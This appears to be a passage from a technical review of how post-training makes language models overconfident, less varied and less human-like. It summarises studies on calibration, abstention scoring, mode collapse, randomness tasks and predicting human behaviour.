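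Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training. Part of this increase is harmless, because the post-trained models gave far more answers with high confidence, both right and wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave about four times as many confident answers, and the number that were correct rose from 1,406 to 4,996. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose fourfold. Answers with at least 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did.

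Users often can't catch these errors by asking again and checking whether the answer changes. When the researchers sampled ten new answers for each confident error, the post-trained models repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases.

The same paper follows Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, through its training. Confident errors numbered 63 in the base model, 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Their share of all confident answers rose from 4% to 8%, then 12%, then 13%, so most of the increase came before RLVR. Tan and colleagues likewise found that Olmo 2 was worse calibrated than its base model after every post-training stage.

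The damage SFT does to calibration is harder to explain, since SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training. But SFT datasets are much smaller, and developers often train on them several times, so a model can memorise the answers. It also learns to imitate confident answers to questions it could not have answered itself. Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss accepting only one correct token at each position, but this is equally true of pre-training.

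### The chat format and the weights

A post-trained model normally receives questions in a chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. To find out whether this format causes the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Confident errors | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
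| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the format, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so the counts do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the effect.

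The comparison is also less controlled than the paper describes. The base models' prompt had an instruction and two solved examples, while the prompt without the chat format had only the question. The missing examples could have affected the models' confidence too.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on MMLU, giving the base model and the post-trained model without the chat format the same prompt. Across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, ECE averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. The change in weights accounted for more than four fifths of the increase in this test. The format may matter more when a model writes an answer than when it picks a letter, but both experiments show that changing the weights is enough to make a model overconfident.

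### How far these results reach

The exact multiples in Huang and colleagues' study are unreliable. The post-trained Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in their main comparison, a 35-fold increase over the base model, but 924 in the three-condition test, a 10-fold increase, on what they describe as the same questions. The base models also made so few confident errors that a few dozen more or fewer would change the multiple a great deal.

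In the main results, accuracy fell after post-training for all five models, including from 55.3% to 45.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A drop in accuracy raises ECE even if confidence stays the same, so this drop could explain up to about 10 of the 24 points by which the model's ECE rose. However, a breakdown by dataset in the paper's appendix shows accuracy rising. The MMLU results don't have this problem, because accuracy rose by nearly five points on average while calibration got worse.

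A program marked the answers by looking for the correct name or a known alias. It could have marked correct answers wrong, so two people checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493. They did not check the less confident answers, so marking mistakes could still have contributed to the lower accuracy.

The confidence measure suits answers of a few words. In a full sentence, a model can phrase the same fact in many ways, which lowers the average probability even if it is certain of the fact. One fine-tuned version of Mistral that answered in sentences made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model, though it was hardly more cautious. The results therefore provide little evidence about long replies.

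The five models are also small, at 7 to 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, the larger model in each family was better calibrated after post-training than the smaller one. With the chat format, Llama 3.1's ECE was 0.17 at 8 billion parameters and 0.11 at 70 billion. But GPT-4's plots suggest that size alone does not remove the problem.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A model can state its confidence in words even if its token probabilities are misleading. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked several assistants for an answer and the probability that it was correct. They could not see most of these models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from how often ten sampled answers agreed. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.140 with this estimate and 0.068 with its stated confidence. The error fell to 0.050 when ChatGPT had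 to give two possible answers with a probability for each. GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 with the sampling estimate and 0.024 with its stated confidence in a single answer.

The method worked less well on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where ChatGPT's ECE was still 0.389 with one answer and 0.203 with four. For Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, stated confidence lowered ECE but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

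Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much poorer calibration when they asked models about each of the four options to an MMLU question in turn. The percentages that post-trained models stated in the chat format had an ECE of 0.41 to 0.71, compared with 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models. Three of every four options were wrong, and the post-trained models gave the wrong ones percentages that were too high. Tian and colleagues asked only about answers the models had chosen and made no comparison with base models, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

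Models stated higher confidence in an option when it appeared as their own answer. Moving the same option from the assistant's turn to the user's lowered stated confidence by 18 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.18. Developers can make this change without retraining the model.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

If the base model is better calibrated, it can be used to estimate confidence in the post-trained model's answers. BaseCal gives the base model the question and the post-trained model's answer, then uses the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.031. Across three models and five datasets, ECE was on average 43% lower than with the best competing method that needs no labelled answers. A version that needs less compute estimates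 the base model's probabilities from the post-trained model's internal state and achieved a 35% reduction.

On harder questions, much of the overconfidence remained. ECE on the Natural Questions dataset fell only from 0.453 to 0.246. If correct answers are available for some questions, an older method called temperature scaling does better, with an ECE of 0.046 on the same dataset. It raises the probabilities to a power chosen to fit those answers, then rescales them to sum to 1. With a power of 0.25, for example, probabilities of 99% and 1% become 76% and 24%.

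BaseCal also requires the base model, which many developers keep private. Neither method changes the model's replies, so users benefit only if the software displays the confidence or withholds doubtful answers.

Another option is to change the training so that it stops widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. The DPO loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so Huang and colleagues capped it. After one pass through the data, Mistral-7B made 1,591 confident errors with the cap and 1,630 without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the cap and 2,409 without it. The cap therefore mainly prevents the harm caused by very long training.

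### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess that might be right is better than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly attributes the loss of calibration to developers rarely measuring it.

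Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question, give zero points for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive only if $p>t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. Stating the threshold lets a single model do well whether the user wants a best guess or only safe answers. The paper does not test what happens when developers train on such scores.

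A reward can also directly target the percentage a model states as its confidence. *Position* (2026) describes rewards based on proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a model that reports its true chance of being right. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.27 if it states 95%.

### How often current models guess

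The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test introduced with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16 has a rate of 24/40, or 60%.

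In autumn 2026, the rate varied widely among the leading models. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate of guessing can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy, though it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed 88% of the time in late 2025. All these models went through post-training, so post-training does not inevitably lead to frequent guessing. But the test includes no base models for comparison, and it measures whether a model declines to answer, which is only indirectly related to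 calibration.

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In a September 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but it answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

In Artificial Analysis' main ranking, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the total score and avoiding wrong guesses another 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and would get 4 more right by guessing at the rest. It would score 6.4 of the 15 available points if it guessed on the other 40 questions, and 11 if it declined to answer them.

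## Less varied and less human-like output

A model that gives nearly all its probability to one reply will write that reply nearly every time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) gives an example in which an assistant is asked five separate times for a joke about coffee. Each time it gives the same pun, about a coffee that filed a police report because it "got mugged". Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. It is a serious problem for someone who wants ten story ideas or hopes to simulate the answers of a thousand different people, though it matters little to someone who wants one joke.

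### Wording, meaning and correct solutions

Researchers measure variety of wording and variety of meaning separately, because sentences such as "It will rain tomorrow" and "Expect wet weather on Tuesday" can mean the same thing with no words in common. For wording, they count the distinct sequences of one to five words in a set of replies. They divide that count by the number that random draws would give, so that long replies don't score lower just for being long.

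For meaning, a separate model turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average distance between all pairs of embeddings, and it is 0 if every reply means the same. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to estimate how many really different replies a set contains:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

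Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the replies, divided by the number of replies. Suppose 16 replies contain eight copies each of two unrelated jokes. Two of the $\lambda_i$ are then 0.5 and the rest are 0, which gives a Vendi score of 2. The average distance is 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs of replies contain different jokes.

Neither measure accounts for the quality of the replies. A sum can be wrong in many ways, so a model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied, but this loss of variety does no harm. Where a program can check the answers, researchers therefore also measure variety among just the correct replies.

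### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from the base model to the finished assistants. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics and stories, and drew 16 replies to each prompt. For Olmo 3 Think they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's:

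| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

By the Vendi score, 16 replies from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct replies, compared with about 1.8 for 16 replies from the finished assistants. Variety of wording did not fall in the same way. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it told more similar stories in more varied words.

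The 38% loss for Instruct is relative to the base model. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, and this second round raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Two models had written nearly all of Think's fine-tuning data, while a wider range of models wrote Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data determines when variety disappears. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had already lost variety. They did not compare two datasets that differed only in the number of sources.

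RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO, kept its variety but was much less reliable. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Making Think answer without reasoning first lowered its accuracy by as much as 32% on some tests, but its answers stayed almost as similar to each other as before. The loss of variety was therefore in the model's weights and did not depend on the reasoning format.

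### How much of the loss was wrong answers

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was real narrowing, and how much came from making fewer mistakes, by comparing the fall in variety among all replies with the fall among correct ones. For example, if variety drops by 0.20 overall and by 0.12 among correct replies, 60% of the loss is real narrowing. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of explicit constraints such as word limits, 57 to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests, MBPP and HumanEval respectively.

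On HumanEval, almost all of the lost variety came from incorrect programs. However, embeddings may miss differences in how programs work. A separate measure of program structure suggests that Think's correct programs were rather alike, but the paper compares Think's figure on HumanEval with the base model's on MBPP, a different benchmark, so the size of the difference between the models is unclear.

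When a model's correct answers become less varied, sampling many answers and taking the most common one improves its score less. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Part of this gap arises because Think already scored 93%, which left it little room to improve. A fairer comparison is an algebra test on which the mathematics version of RL-Zero and Think without its reasoning both scored about 49% before voting. Voting raised RL-Zero's score by 15 points and Think's by 7, and Think's correct answers were half as varied.

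### What RLHF itself removes

The two assistants lost about two thirds of the base model's variety of meaning, even though none of these Olmo 3 models went through RLHF in the strict sense. People who compare a base model with an assistant can therefore easily blame RLHF for an effect of the SFT data.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested RLHF more directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than after SFT alone, though they contradicted or implied one another about as often. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike,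 which suggests that the model had come to use one style whatever the input.

The reward model alone does not explain that last effect. When Kirk and colleagues used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, summaries of different posts stayed as varied as before. They found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF in models trained to follow general instructions, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long replies.

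So RLHF can narrow output after SFT, at least in summarising. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, DPO and two related methods, all starting from the same SFT model. The replies were generally less varied in meaning than the SFT model's, although an average over several measures showed little difference. These results are consistent with those for Olmo 3. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, thousands of Reddit users wrote the summaries used for SFT, so SFT probably left plenty of variety for RLHF to remove. DPO likewise removed 23% of the base model's variety from Olmo 3 Instruct but only 4% from Think, which already had little variety left.

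### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require unpredictable output. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models favoured 7 slightly, while the post-trained versions favoured it strongly, as people tend to. Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct, answered 7 most of the time.

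When asked for a sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10, the post-trained models covered the range more evenly, but mainly because they avoided repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which random draws produce only 0.15% of the time. The base models most often produced three repeats, as random draws do.

West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that could read their probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors the program played whatever beat the model's likeliest move. In hide-and-seek it searched the likeliest of seven hiding places. These are the net scores, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

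| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

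The base models scored best in every column, though even they were far from random. In hide-and-seek, SFT accounted for more than half of the decline from the base model to the finished Tülu 3. In rock-paper-scissors, it accounted for only a fifth to a third, and most of the rest came with DPO. No human opponent could read a model's probabilities, so these scores exaggerate how much predictability would hurt a model in an ordinary game.

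In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) followed this change through the training of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. They worded each of 15 random-choice tasks in 100 ways, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to formal phrasing. In the base models, the wording strongly affected which numbers came up. After SFT, every wording gave nearly the same pattern, which resembled one that the base model had already produced for some wording. Some resemblance is expected, because the comparison used the closest of 100 base-model patterns. DPO and reinforcement learning then usually concentrated more probability on the same favourites, though choosing a number from 1 to 500 was an exception.

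West and Potts had three 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems on four everyday topics. For each topic, people compared 15 poems in pairs to find the most original, the most pleasant and the most liked. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen by chance about once in 81 times if the three models were equally likely to write it. It never wrote the most pleasant one. A poem by the finished Tülu 3 model begins "Rich aroma fills the air / As morning dawns, with coffee's care", while one by the base model ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" People's overall preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). With only four topics, these results are suggestive evidence about taste but a poor guide to the size of the difference.

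### Counting only usable output

A base model's variety is worth less if much of its output is useless. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore gave no credit for differences between failed outputs. They asked models to write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and counted two working programs as different only if they gave different results on the same inputs.

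On this measure, models trained on preferences were more varied than base models and SFT models. Their working programs included more duplicates than those of the SFT models, but far more of their programs worked. If one model writes 8 working programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 30, half of them duplicates, the second still supplies 15 different programs to the first's 8. Shypula and colleagues found the same advantage on 100 creative writing prompts, but there an AI judge scored both quality and similarity, and such a judge may favour an assistant's style.

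A user who needs many valid programs is probably better off with an assistant, even though its successful attempts are more alike than a base model's. Someone who wants one striking line of poetry and is willing to discard many attempts may do better with a base model.

### Does maximising reward cause the narrowing?

One explanation is that the objective itself favours a few replies. The best possible model under a KL penalty keeps two replies in their original proportions only if their rewards are equal. Reward models rarely give two replies exactly the same score, and a weak penalty magnifies small differences. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, if one joke scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150.

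If this were the main cause, a stronger KL penalty should preserve variety. Kirk and colleagues tried one, and the summaries became both worse and less varied, which they could not explain. RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety without a KL penalty, probably because the program that checks its answers gives every correct solution the same reward, so training does less to favor one correct solution over another.

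Other remedies change what the training rewards. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects rare but good replies as training examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Both address the cause more directly than a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose output SFT may already have made less varied.

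### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the people who compare replies. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the reply really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model gives

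$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Equally good replies no longer keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. For example, suppose two equally good jokes have base probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $\beta$ is also 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the more common joke rises to 69%. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the exponent is 6 and it rises to 92%. A slight preference for familiar text can therefore reduce the rarer joke's probability from 40% to 8%.

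To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find a reply more helpful if it was more probable under a base model, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. The cause of this effect is less certain than its direction, because equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimate also uses the average probability per token, while the formula needs the probability of the whole reply, so one can't insert 0.57 into it directly.

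The remedy they propose is a prompt that asks for several replies and a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They call this verbalized sampling. Asking for five replies without the probabilities already helps a good deal, as these average scores for variety of meaning show:

| Task | One reply at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
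| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The plain list accounts for 59 to 89% of the gain. For stories, however, human raters noticed almost no benefit from the plain list and a clear one when the prompt asked for probabilities. An independent test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) was less favourable. When GPT-4o was asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, also asking for probabilities lowered its coverage of the possible answers from 92.8% to 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

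*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the prompt recovers about two thirds of the base model's variety, so much of that variety must survive in the weights even when repeated requests produce the same joke. This is weak evidence about what caused the loss, because the prompt also helps models that have only had SFT, where nobody compared replies. Raters' taste can also explain the large loss of variety during Olmo 3 Think's SFT only indirectly, through the models that wrote the data.

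### Narrow training data

The data explanation fits the results for Olmo 3 best. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a clear case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) propose in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that SFT narrows output in two ways. On a small dataset, the model learns the common patterns and neglects the rare ones, and it forgets some of the variety it had from pre-training. They change the SFT loss to limit how confident training makes the model and to give more weight to tokens the model predicts badly. With a typical setting, a correct token with a probability of 0.1 gets about 40 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9. In their tests on several models, this made replies more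 varied without a noticeable loss of quality.

Drawing on more sources is the simpler remedy, and the partial recovery of Olmo 3 Instruct suggests that it works up to a point. Instruct still ended slightly below Think, because DPO and reinforcement learning removed much of the variety that the broader data had restored. SFT doesn't have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the right amount of variety whether it starts with too much or too little.

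### Predicting what people do

Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for human participants, for example to estimate how people would react to a policy. A good stand-in has to reproduce people's mistakes and disagreements, which post-training tends to remove. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, covering 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses.

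In one experiment, a participant presses one key if a word such as "seaplane" exists and another if it doesn't. The model receives the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, and gives a probability for each possible response. Its score is the logarithmic loss used in pre-training, computed on the participant's actual responses, so lower is better. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the actual response.

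Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, but the differences were small. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, for which 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The average $d$ was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the base model beats one from the instruction-tuned model about 53% of the time, which a researcher would hardly notice in a single experiment.

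Overconfidence alone could produce such a result, since this loss penalises a model for being too sure even when its favourite response is the one most people choose. But Binz and colleagues also found that the post-trained models' favourite responses matched people's choices less often than the base models' did, so post-training must also have changed which responses the models favour. The largest gaps were in experiments on language and reasoning. One plausible reason is that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that shape human reasoning.

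The gap for instruction-tuned models has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

Binz and colleagues found that describing a participant in the prompt, with details such as age, gender, nationality and education, did not help models make predictions about individuals. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. Matching a whole group is a different task. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked to donate to a charity. When GPT-4.1 proposed several possible replies at each turn, with probabilities, the spread of donations came closer to that of real participants. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on the real conversations.

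Fine-tuning can also make a model better at predicting human behaviour. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of the experiments in Psych-201. On experiments that were not in its training data, fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average $d$ of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. Ordinary post-training makes models less human-like because of what it trains them to produce, and a developer who wants a model of human behaviour can train for that instead.
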